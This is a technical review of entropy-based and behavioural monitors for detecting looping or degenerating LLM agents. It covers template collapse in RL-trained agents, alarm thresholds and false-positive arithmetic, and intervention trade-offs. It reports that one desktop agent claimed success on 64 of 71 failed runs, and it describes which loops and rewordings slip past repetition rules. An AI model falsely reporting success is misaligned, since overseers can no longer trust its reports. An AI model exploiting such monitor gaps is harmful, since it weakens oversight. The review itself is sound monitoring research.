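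Verma calls the first case "wasted compression" and the second "productive compression", and distinguishes them using held-out accuracy, pass@k, the spread of rewards and response length. This is sensible advice for someone running a training job, but if held-out accuracy determines whether a fall in entropy was productive, a developer could monitor accuracy directly. Entropy would still be useful if it fell before accuracy levelled off, and Cui and colleagues' predictions from the first 36 steps suggest that it can help to forecast a plateau.

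A monitor can't use Verma's main test while an agent is running, because the test relies on held-out accuracy and nobody yet knows whether the agent's current task will succeed.

### The normal level moves with training

An entropy threshold set for one checkpoint may be useless for the next. If a low-entropy alarm were set at 0.18, about half the starting level of Jin and colleagues' model, it would sound on almost every healthy response after ordinary GRPO, when entropy averages 0.018. After GRPO with the higher upper limit, the average is 0.539, so entropy would have to fall by two-thirds before the alarm sounded. The two trained models have nearly the same maths accuracy, at 45.0% and 44.0%. This is an inference from training results, as none of these studies tested an alarm on successive checkpoints.

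Training can also raise or lower action entropy. *ENVS* (2026) compared agents that operate graphical interfaces. It sampled eight actions in each of 54 situations and grouped them by type and screen position. Compared with the original model, action entropy was higher after supervised training on collected examples and lower after reinforcement learning.

Dividing each entropy reading by the checkpoint's normal level would help, but a loop would still stand out less in a model whose normal entropy is low. If a loop brings token entropy down to 0.005, that is a more than 70-fold drop from a normal level of 0.37 but less than a fourfold drop from 0.018. Brief stretches of near-certainty are common even in healthy text, so an alarm on the lower-entropy model would have to wait longer before triggering or produce more false positives.

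The shift may also be uneven across tasks. Jin and colleagues found that, during maths training, the model's entropy when reading prompts fell faster for maths than for other subjects. An operator would therefore need a baseline measured with the current checkpoint on the kind of work the agent does. This is harder with a commercial interface, where the provider can update the model without publishing entropy figures.

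Even when measured accurately, policy entropy is an average over many responses, so it can't show whether a particular run has degenerated. If 1% of responses are stuck in loops with almost no entropy and the rest average 0.40 nats, policy entropy is about 0.396. Developers also usually measure it at the training temperature, often 1, while the deployed agent may run at a lower one. They can treat the training figure as a sign that an old threshold needs replacing, but they have to set the new one from healthy runs of the deployed agent at its actual temperature.

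## Reasoning that stays varied but ignores the input

Even an entropy threshold tuned to the right checkpoint and task could miss template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on its input.

### Fixed phrasing after training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported an early sign of the problem in *RAGEN*, where they used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models as agents. The tasks included FrozenLake, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a gambling game with two options, Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always gave a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gave 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing.

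Before training, the model wrote varied guesses about what the names of the two arms might imply. After 150 training steps, its responses were near copies of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon". Dragon was the better choice, so the agent had learned the right answer but no longer gave reasons for it. On both the gambling game and Sokoban, performance improved early in training and later collapsed. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the "Echo Trap".

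They looked for early signs in the training curves. On FrozenLake, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same prompt dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Sokoban, both fell together near step 10. In the gambling game, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, but the average reward kept rising until step 120. Stopping at the first warning would have cost the agent 50 steps of improvement. (These figures come from PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards.)

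Entropy also tended to become unstable before rewards fell. It declined steadily when learning went well, so the team treats rapid rises and erratic changes as bad signs. But they list falling entropy as a mark of the Echo Trap too, and say a sharp drop may mean the model has settled too early. A developer would therefore have to judge how fast a healthy decline should be.

Over 200 steps, the agents' reasoning also shrank from 66 tokens to 18 in the gambling game and from 307 to 90 on Sokoban, probably because the rewards depended almost entirely on results. In one Sokoban game, the agent planned to "push the target", which is impossible, but still got the box into place two turns later and earned a positive reward.

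*GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar failure in agents that read images. In a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the agent began to write that it should add "10" to its formula, whatever the state of the game. This happened with both 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, and training for twice as long didn't help. *GTR* also attributes the failure to rewards that depend only on actions. In these experiments the reasoning lost variety as well as relevance, so a low-entropy alarm might have caught the problem.

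### Variety within an input and between inputs

A year after *RAGEN*, much of the same team described a harder case, template collapse, in *RAGEN-2*. The model still words its reasoning in many ways, but it uses the same set of wordings for every input.

Let $X$ be the input and $Z$ the reasoning that the model writes. The total entropy of the reasoning, over all inputs, has two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

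$H(Z\mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once the input is fixed, averaged over inputs. $I(X;Z)$ is the mutual information between input and reasoning, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input that produced it. It is the average of

$$\log_2 \frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)},$$

where $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability of a reasoning text given its own input and $p(z)$ is its average probability over all inputs.

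Suppose a model receives one of eight equally likely inputs and has four equally likely phrasings for each. If every input has its own four phrasings, each phrasing has probability 1/4 given its input and 1/32 overall. The ratio is 8, so the mutual information is 3 bits. If all eight inputs share the same four phrasings, both probabilities are 1/4 and the mutual information is zero.

| | Each input has its own phrasings | All inputs share the same phrasings |
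|---|---|---|
| Different texts | 32 | 4 |
| Mutual information, $I(X;Z)$ | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Entropy within an input, $H(Z\mid X)$ | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Total entropy, $H(Z)$ | 5 bits | 2 bits |

Within-input entropy is 2 bits in both cases, so a monitor that measures only this quantity cannot distinguish them. Token entropy has the same limitation, because the model computes its next-token probabilities with the input in the context. Sampling more responses to the same input doesn't help. The monitor can distinguish the two cases only by comparing responses to different inputs.

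Entropy and mutual information can each be high or low, which gives four combinations:

| | High mutual information | Low mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| **High entropy within an input** | Varied reasoning that fits the input | Template collapse |
| **Low entropy within an input** | Consistent reasoning that fits the input | Nearly the same text for every input |

The repeated Dragon sentence and the repeated "10" belong in the bottom right. No entropy threshold can separate the left column from the right.

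### Matching reasoning to its prompt

Nobody can list every text a model might write, so *RAGEN-2* estimates mutual information with a retrieval test:

1. The training software takes a batch of prompts and the reasoning that the model wrote for each.
2. For each reasoning text, a language model calculates how probable the text would be after every prompt in the batch. It only scores the existing text and doesn't write anything new.
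3. The text passes if its true prompt gives it the highest probability.
4. The share of texts that pass is the retrieval accuracy.

With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores its input would pass about 1.6% of the time by chance. The main experiments used eight prompts per batch, so the chance rate was 12.5%. Wang, Gui and colleagues describe the same test as a search in *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where the reasoning is the query and its source prompt is the correct result.

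In Sokoban, for example, an agent could write "I'll walk to the box and push it onto the target" for any board, and rewording the sentence wouldn't help a reader identify which board it had seen. "The box is directly below the target, so I'll go under it and push up" is more informative because it fits only some boards.

An agent can pass this test with bad reasoning, because the test only measures whether the reasoning contains information about its prompt. For example, an agent that copies out the board and then moves at random would pass, and so would one that makes a different mistake on each board. But a healthy agent would do badly if every prompt in the batch called for the same reasoning.

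### How well mutual information predicts success

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did, while within-input entropy stayed high. Retrieval accuracy was therefore a useful early warning for developers during training.

In the unfiltered run the paper plots, entropy spiked as retrieval accuracy fell, although the paper describes template collapse as undetectable from entropy. *RAGEN* had treated such spikes as a bad sign, so a developer following its advice might have noticed that something had changed. But the developer couldn't have told from entropy alone whether the new variety was useful exploration or reworded boilerplate.

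Wang and colleagues also compared runs with different entropy bonuses, different penalties for moving away from the original model, and different amounts of the filtering described below. The rank correlation with success rate was +0.39 for the best measure of mutual information, a standardised score for whole trajectories, and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures.

A correlation of 0.39 is modest, since ranking the runs by mutual information would explain about 15% of the variation in their ranking by success. A correlation of this size would need about 26 independent runs to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 0.39 is also the highest correlation among several related measures, and picking the best of a group tends to exaggerate its strength. The correlation for entropy, −0.14, is close to zero and would need nearly 200 runs to reach significance, so it is weak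 support for the paper's conclusion that entropy "points in the wrong direction".

The result also depends on which runs were compared. Filtering raised both mutual information and success, while bonuses and penalties mostly changed entropy. With fewer filtered runs, the correlation might have been weaker.

A separate set of Sokoban experiments gives a less favourable picture. These four results show the highest success rate in each run, with the other two measures taken at the same step:

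| Prompts used for training | Success | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | 2.76 |
| Most varied rewards, making up 90% of total variance | 38% | 84% | 1.64 |
| Reward variance at least 20% of the highest in the batch | 45% | 36% | 3.01 |
| Chosen by response length | 16% | 91% | 1.65 |

The most successful run had the lowest retrieval accuracy, and the least successful had the highest. Across all 12 settings, the rank correlation with success is about −0.16 for retrieval accuracy and −0.04 for entropy. These results cover only one task, and measuring at each run's peak leaves out any later collapse. Retrieval accuracy may be more useful for detecting that a particular run is deteriorating than for ranking different runs at their best.

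The unfiltered run's 54% accuracy is also far above chance. At that point, its reasoning had become more generic than in some other runs but still contained a good deal of information about the board.

### Why reasoning might lose touch with the input

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which every attempt gets about the same reward. The model learns little or nothing about the task from these prompts, but the entropy bonus and the penalty for moving away from the original model still affect the update because neither depends on the reward. Generic sentences in many different wordings earn as large an entropy bonus as specific reasoning does.

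They prove an upper limit on how strongly a prompt's rewards can change the model:

$$\lVert g(x)\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the part of the update that comes from the task, $\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)$ is the variance of the rewards for prompt $x$, and $s$ is the direction that would make a sampled response more likely. If the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the responses are otherwise similar, the limit falls by a factor of 10, but the bonus and the penalty don't shrink with it.

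If a share $\alpha$ of the responses comes from a template shared across inputs, mutual information falls to at most $1-\alpha$ times its former value. In the example with eight inputs, using that template half of the time would cut mutual information from 3 bits to 1.5 or less.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can make the problem worse. Sokoban deducts 0.1 points for each action. Suppose half of the attempts end with −1.0, and the other half take one more useless step and end with −1.1. After the division, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had solved the puzzle and half had failed.

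To test the role of reward variance, the team sorted Sokoban prompts into quarters and trained a separate model on each:

| Reward variance of the prompts | Success | Mutual information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The model trained on the quarter with the highest reward variance succeeded almost twice as often as the model trained on the lowest quarter, though their entropies were similar. This is good evidence that low reward variance harms performance and weakens the link between reasoning and input.

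This result is weaker evidence that the bonus and the penalty cause the damage, because a model would learn little from prompts with uniform rewards anyway. In an appendix to the paper, mutual information stayed stable in runs that used entropy bonuses or penalties as stabilisers, but fell sharply in the unfiltered baseline. A strong penalty should help preserve the link between input and reasoning, since it keeps the model close to the original, whose reasoning presumably did depend on the input. A more direct test would be to train on the lowest quarter with both terms removed and check whether the reasoning still became generic.

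### Training on prompts with varied rewards

The proposed remedy, SNR-Aware Filtering (SNR is short for signal-to-noise ratio), leaves out prompts that teach the model little. In each round, it calculates the variance of the rewards for each prompt and sorts the prompts from highest variance to lowest. It then updates the model only on the smallest set of prompts that together account for 90% of the total variance.

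For example, if eight prompts have variances of 10, 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 20. The first three add up to 18, so the software drops the other five. *RAGEN* had already shown that a simpler filter could help. On FrozenLake, keeping the 75% of prompts with the most varied rewards extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse.

The table shows the highest success rate during training, without and with the newer filter. In MetaMathQA, the agent answers maths questions and can retry them. In Countdown, it combines numbers to reach a target.

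| Algorithm and model | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |
| PPO, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.4% → 43.2% | 84.6% → 84.4% | 86.1% → 89.8% | 99.2% → 98.0% |

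Filtering raised the average across tasks in every configuration Wang and colleagues tried, but the gains varied a lot by task. Sokoban improved in all four rows of the results table, while Countdown had almost no room to improve. Small differences may be noise, since the success rate with filtering for what appears to be the same Sokoban setup ranges from 23.6% to 38% in different parts of the paper.

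The filter works best when some prompts have much more varied rewards than others. With GRPO on FrozenLake, reward variance was fairly similar across prompts, so the filter discarded prompts about as useful as the ones it kept. It also stopped helping when the game's outcomes were made highly random, because luck then produced much of the variance.

Choosing prompts by entropy raised the highest success rate on Sokoban only from 17% to 20%, and the run still collapsed later.

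### Testing a single deployed agent

A deployed agent usually works on one task at a time, so the retrieval test has no batch of prompts to compare. An operator could create a batch by saving 63 prompts from earlier tasks and scoring the agent's current reasoning against those and the current prompt. For 500 tokens of reasoning, that means scoring 32,000 tokens, plus the prompts. The operator would also need an interface that returns probabilities for supplied text, or a second model to do the scoring.

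The result would depend largely on which prompts were saved. If the agent is repairing a database and the other prompts are about holidays and invoices, a single mention of a table would be enough to identify the right prompt. The saved prompts should describe the same kind of job with different details, such as other databases with other faults. One pass or failure would mean little, so the operator would need results from many steps.

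Template collapse develops during training, so it makes more sense to test each new checkpoint once, before deployment, when a batch of prompts is easy to assemble. This test could still miss an agent that falls back on templates only for unfamiliar tasks.

Another approach is to change what the agent sees and check whether its behaviour changes. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) did this with six open models in ALFWorld. They edited an observation so that the correct next action changed, then measured responsiveness as the shift in the agent's action probabilities. If removing a bowl from a cupboard cuts the probability of "take bowl" from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent's responsiveness is 0.7; if the agent ignores the edit, it is zero.

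Chen and Chen's strongest agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with reinforcement learning, solved 91.8% of unfamiliar games, and still solved 74.6% when they blanked out every observation. The agent still had some information about each game because the harness also gave it a list of permitted actions, in which "take bowl" appeared only when a bowl was present. When they blanked the observations and also added false options to the list, success fell to 23.9%.

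The same agent almost completely ignored reports of failure. When the researchers replaced the feedback from a successful action with "Nothing happens", its responsiveness was 0.03. In other games, 403 actions really did fail, and the agent immediately retried only 13 of them. It still won most of those games, because it discovered the problem later, when its next action was impossible. A high success rate can therefore hide an agent's failure to read part of its input.

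This test needs no other prompts, and an operator can estimate the action probabilities by sampling. A monitor could run it on a copy of the agent's context, without executing the sampled actions. But the test only works with edits that should change the agent's next action. An agent that has just saved a file may be right to run the tests next, whatever the confirmation message contains. The monitor also needs a baseline for ordinary randomness. Irrelevant edits changed the strongest agent's actions by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sampling again without an edit changed them by 0.20.

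Editing observations tests the agent's actions, while retrieval tests its reasoning. The results can differ because an agent can write the same generic plan for every task and still choose actions that fit its observations.

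## From an entropy reading to a usable alarm

An entropy alarm is most likely to work for loops, because no entropy threshold detects template collapse and the evidence on drift is contradictory. Even for loops, developers have to settle several design questions before they can interpret a reading.

### Which entropy, and over what window

Which entropy to monitor depends on the kind of loop. Token entropy falls during text loops, while the slow decline before action loops showed up in action entropy. For coding agents, a compromise is to average token entropy over each turn. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this using the ten most probable tokens at each position. Low-entropy turns more often included a repeated tool call or a tool error, or fell within a long stretch of reading and searching. The paper uses this finding to penalise such turns in training,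 so it reports no false positive rate for an alarm.

Whole turns also make a better window than a fixed number of tokens. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) plots token entropy for a coding agent and a search agent. Entropy tends to jump at the start of each action and decline as the model completes it, so a 50-token average would swing throughout a healthy run.

Averaging over more turns gives a steadier reading but a later alarm. If entropy drops abruptly from 0.5 bits to 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2, a four-turn average falls below the threshold on the fourth turn at the lower level, and a ten-turn average on the eighth.

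### Against which baseline

A fixed threshold is the simplest option, but a new checkpoint, harness or temperature can change the normal entropy level. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) replaced a desktop agent's planning model with a stronger one and kept their monitor's old threshold, and the false positive rate tripled. Their monitor tracks the agent's behaviour and doesn't use entropy.

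Comparing a run with its own past requires no other runs, but it assumes that the run started well. A moving baseline can also hide a slow decline. If entropy falls by 1% per turn, it falls 63% over 100 turns, yet each ten-turn average is only about 10% below the one before.

Comparing a turn's entropy with that of other turns from the same task controls for the task's difficulty. Li, Jiang and colleagues pool the turns from 16 attempts at a task and treat the 20% with the lowest entropy as suspect. This works in training, but a deployed agent rarely attempts a task 16 times, and the rule flags 20% of the turns even if every attempt is healthy.

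The most practical baseline is probably a set of healthy runs on similar tasks, matched by turn number and type of action. Kumar and colleagues do part of this with other measurements. For each type of action, they record how long successful steps take, how much the agent writes and how much the screen changes, then score how far a new step departs from that pattern. The same method should work for entropy, so that the alarm compares a new search with searches from healthy runs rather than with edits.

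### One direction or two, and for how long

A loop alarm should respond only to falls in entropy. Responding to rises as well can cause more false alarms, since two alarms that each sound on 5% of healthy runs can together sound on up to 10%. The extra false alarms might be acceptable if high entropy reliably indicated incoherence, but so far it hasn't.

Requiring several low readings in a row removes most false alarms. If each turn of a healthy run has an independent 10% chance of a low reading, a 100-turn run is almost certain to contain one, but has only about an 8% chance of containing three in a row. The true figure would be higher because neighbouring turns tend to be alike. Waiting for three low readings also delays the alarm by two turns. A cumulative sum, such as the one Duan and colleagues applied to hidden states, can instead trigger the alarm despite an occasional normal reading.

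These choices interact, so it makes sense to set the final threshold by counting false alarms on whole runs. Kumar and colleagues use a procedure called Learn-then-Test:

1. They set aside some successful runs that played no part in building the monitor.
2. They start with a very strict threshold and count how many of these runs trigger the alarm.
3. They test whether the count is low enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a false positive rate above the chosen limit.
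4. If it is, they try a slightly looser threshold. They stop at the first one that fails the test and keep the last one that passed.

The procedure needs no examples of failure, but a low limit on false alarms requires many healthy runs. Even with no false alarms, it takes 29 runs to establish a rate below 10% and 149 for a rate below 2%. The guarantee also stops holding when the agent or its work changes. *E-valuator* (2025) offers a related method that uses step-by-step scores to test a run after every step, while limiting the chance of ever flagging a successful run.

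### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that looks good on a balanced test set can still give mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where most runs are healthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs will loop, and a detector catches 75% of them with a false positive rate of 30%. Duan and colleagues achieved roughly these rates with hidden states. The detector gives 75 true alarms and 270 false ones, so only about 22% of its alarms are right.

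In general, if a share $b$ of runs will fail, $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{bD}{bD + (1-b)F}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 runs with a detection rate of 75%:

| Runs that loop | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 75 | 270 | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 75 | 18 | 81% |
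| 1% | 30% | 7.5 | 297 | 2% |
| 1% | 2% | 7.5 | 20 | 27% |

Cutting the false positive rate to 2% would normally mean missing more loops, but it can be worthwhile. If one run in ten loops and the stricter detector caught only 30% of them, 63% of its alarms would still be correct.

### Rules that match repeated actions

The cheap rival to entropy is a rule that looks for the same action again. OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, includes a stuck detector that looks for five patterns since the user's last message:

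| Pattern | Triggers after |
|---|---|
| The same action gives the same result | 4 times |
| The same action gives an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages without user input or progress | 3 in a row |
| Two action–result pairs alternate | 6 cycles |
| The context window repeatedly overflows | Not specified |

The detector is on by default and can halt the run. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, has a similar detector that is off by default. It also catches repeated web searches, malformed tool calls and phrases that repeat at the end of a response.

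Rules like these need no token probabilities, and anyone can see why one triggered, but they miss loops that don't fit their patterns. The OpenHands list, for example, has no entry for a cycle of three different actions. OpenHands also compares the agent's stated thought as well as its action, so it may miss an agent that repeats an identical command but words its reasoning differently each time. It may also miss a loop whose results differ trivially, such as when they include the time of day. No rule of this kind can warn of a loop before the agent has repeated anything.

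Looser matching catches more loops but also flags more legitimate repetition. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, treats nearby clicks as the same action and requires typed text to match exactly. It compares most other actions only by type, so scrolling down a long page can look like a loop. After a match, a second model call therefore checks whether the agent is stuck, and the original action goes ahead unless the check confirms a loop.

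Entropy might fill some of these gaps, since a model could become more certain of its next action even as it varies the wording. No published study seems to have tested this by running an action-entropy alarm and a repeated-action rule on the same agent runs. De Negri and colleagues did make such a comparison for text loops, and the repetition check raised the alarm sooner.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

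The closest evidence on agents comes from *CURA*. Kumar and colleagues monitored an agent on 361 desktop tasks, and it failed 71 of them. The agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the failed runs, so its own reports were little help in detecting failures.

Token log-probabilities predicted failure no better than run length did. The average negative log-probability of the tokens a model samples estimates its average entropy, so this result is discouraging for entropy as a general failure alarm. It is weaker evidence about loops, because many of the 71 failures ended quickly without any repetition.

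Length itself was hard to beat. The total number of output tokens had an AUROC of 0.802 once a run was over, and a combination of eight behavioural signals reached 0.828, a difference that could be chance. The combined monitor did better during runs, at least when the team allowed a moderate number of false alarms:

| Limit on the false positive rate | Failures caught by *CURA* | By output tokens | By step count |
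|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

Anyone proposing an entropy alarm should show that it beats a step counter. Some of *CURA*'s signals are nearly as simple. One counts phrases such as "not working" and "different approach", which appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. The frequency of these phrases alone had an AUROC of 0.760, though failed runs were also 2.4 times as long.

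### How much an early warning could save

*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many tokens a warning could save. The system it studied had separate agents for planning, searching and running code. It attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 67 runs ended without a usable answer.

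Of those failed runs, 56 produced at least one warning. On average, 58% of their tokens came after the first warning. The share was 55% on the easiest questions, 64% on the middle level and 47% on the hardest. The warnings came from repeated actions, searches that found nothing new, consecutive tool errors and similar events in the log, not from token entropy.

These percentages are an upper limit on the savings, because some warned runs recover. The paper's counts show that 83 runs had a warning and 27 of those still produced a usable answer. The warnings therefore had a detection rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 28%. Two-thirds of the warned runs failed, but only because 41% of all runs did. If 10% of all runs had failed, the same rates would have made about a quarter of the warnings correct. The 84% also overstates how well the warnings predict failure, because the system ended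 some runs for repeating themselves, which makes the warning part of the definition of failure.

The team also tried acting on the warnings in ten tasks from the middle level. The system varied its searches after a loop warning and had to open a source after a warning about missing evidence. Eight runs produced usable answers. The share of tokens spent after the warning fell from 64% to 30%, but the 30% figure comes from a single failed run, so the pilot shows little about whether the policy works.

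### Combining entropy with other signals

Entropy may be more useful when combined with other signals. *ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) presents a controller meant to prevent malformed tool calls. Before the model picks each token, the controller calculates three main quantities: the entropy of the most probable tokens, the highest single probability, and the "invalid-token mass", the total probability of tokens the required format forbids at that point.

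A logistic classifier, trained on earlier outputs that did or didn't break the format, turns these into a probability of failure. A set of hand-written rules also scores visible violations and unusual jumps in entropy. The controller takes the higher of the two scores as its risk. At low risk it does nothing. As risk rises, it nudges the logits towards valid tokens, lowers the temperature, blocks invalid tokens, and finally deletes the last few tokens and tries again.

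Invalid-token mass can detect a format error that entropy misses. Suppose a tool call must begin with a bracket, but the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.97 and the bracket 0.03. The entropy is only 0.19 bits, while the invalid-token mass is 0.97. Entropy is higher, at 1 bit, when a model chooses evenly between two valid digits, even though the invalid-token mass is then zero.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the controller raised the share of tool calls that were valid on the first attempt from 20.6% to 58.3%. (The abstract gives the starting figure as 28.3%, but the results for the individual tools average 20.6%.) The share rose from 0% to 97% for search calls but fell from 17% to 0% for e-mail calls, mostly because required fields were missing. Cruz doesn't report results without the entropy input, so it is unknown how much that input contributed.

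The approach depends on a format that specifies exactly which tokens are allowed next. It would be hard to extend to loops or drift, because there is no comparable specification of which next action counts as progress.

### Who can still read the probabilities

Many operators can't compute token entropy because access to token probabilities has shrunk. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support log probabilities or custom temperatures. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log probabilities from any GPT-6 call that uses reasoning. They can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

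Google has also dropped log probabilities from newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer, J_Kvt, later asked on Google's forum why newer models had stopped returning them, and was told that this was intended for all Gemini 3 models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface for calling Claude through OpenAI's software ignores the log probabilities setting and allows only one response per request, so sampling ten candidate actions takes ten requests.

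An operator who can't see the model's token probabilities can still compute tool-call entropy, match repeated actions, count tokens and steps, sample several answers to estimate semantic entropy, or score the agent's text with a second, open-weight model. Missing controls also limit the available remedies, since an operator can't raise a looping agent's temperature if the interface has no temperature setting.

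Closed-model providers could still run entropy alarms themselves. OpenAI already monitors some GPT-6 Astra agents for misalignment and can stop a conversation for review, but it doesn't say whether this monitoring uses entropy.

### What to do when the alarm sounds

An alarm that is right 22% of the time can still be useful if the response to it is mild. Logging the reading takes almost no time and builds up the baseline needed for a better alarm. Asking a person about each alarm takes longer. At five minutes each, the 345 alarms from the earlier example would take 29 hours, compared with 8 hours for the 93 alarms at a false positive rate of 2%.

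Resetting the context can remove information a healthy agent needs, and stopping a healthy agent loses the whole run. With 270 false alarms and 75 true ones, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of ending a loop early is at least 3.6 times the harm of losing a healthy run. With 18 false alarms and the same 75 true ones, a benefit one quarter as large as that harm is enough.

Kumar and colleagues calculated that stopping every run that triggered an alarm with a 10% false positive rate would save 28% of output tokens. It would also cut the success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%, because the alarm would wrongly end a tenth of the successful runs. Calling in a stronger model to correct the agent worked much better. With a looser threshold, this rescued 23 of 70 failed tasks, while 8 of the 46 wrongly flagged successes failed when rerun with the stronger model's help. Overall, the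 success rate rose to 84.5%. The team didn't test calling in the stronger model at random moments, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the alarm.

A second check, like the one in *CANDID*, can make a severe response practical. If a checker confirmed 90% of the 75 true alarms and 10% of the 270 false ones, 71% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. Entropy could serve as the first stage of such a system, where false alarms would trigger only an extra model call.

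Even an accurate alarm can do harm if the agent handles interruptions badly. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the harness intervened by either undoing the agent's last action or adding a warning to its context. On HotPotQA, whose questions require several searches, the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38.5% under the least harmful version of the intervention. GLM-4.7's success rate did not fall under its best version, but no model improved.

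Their explanation is a simple balance. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only when $p > d/(r+d)$. For an agent that fails 10% of its tasks, the rescue rate has to be more than nine times the ruin rate.

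Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring these rates on about 50 tasks before switching any intervention on. In their pilot on ALFWorld, the game of household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. Those rates put the break-even failure rate at 82%, so the formula predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the better kind of intervention. But the pilot had so few successes that the 56% is based on about five tasks in each pass. If an agent usually succeeds, 50 tasks would contain too few failures to estimate the rescue rate.
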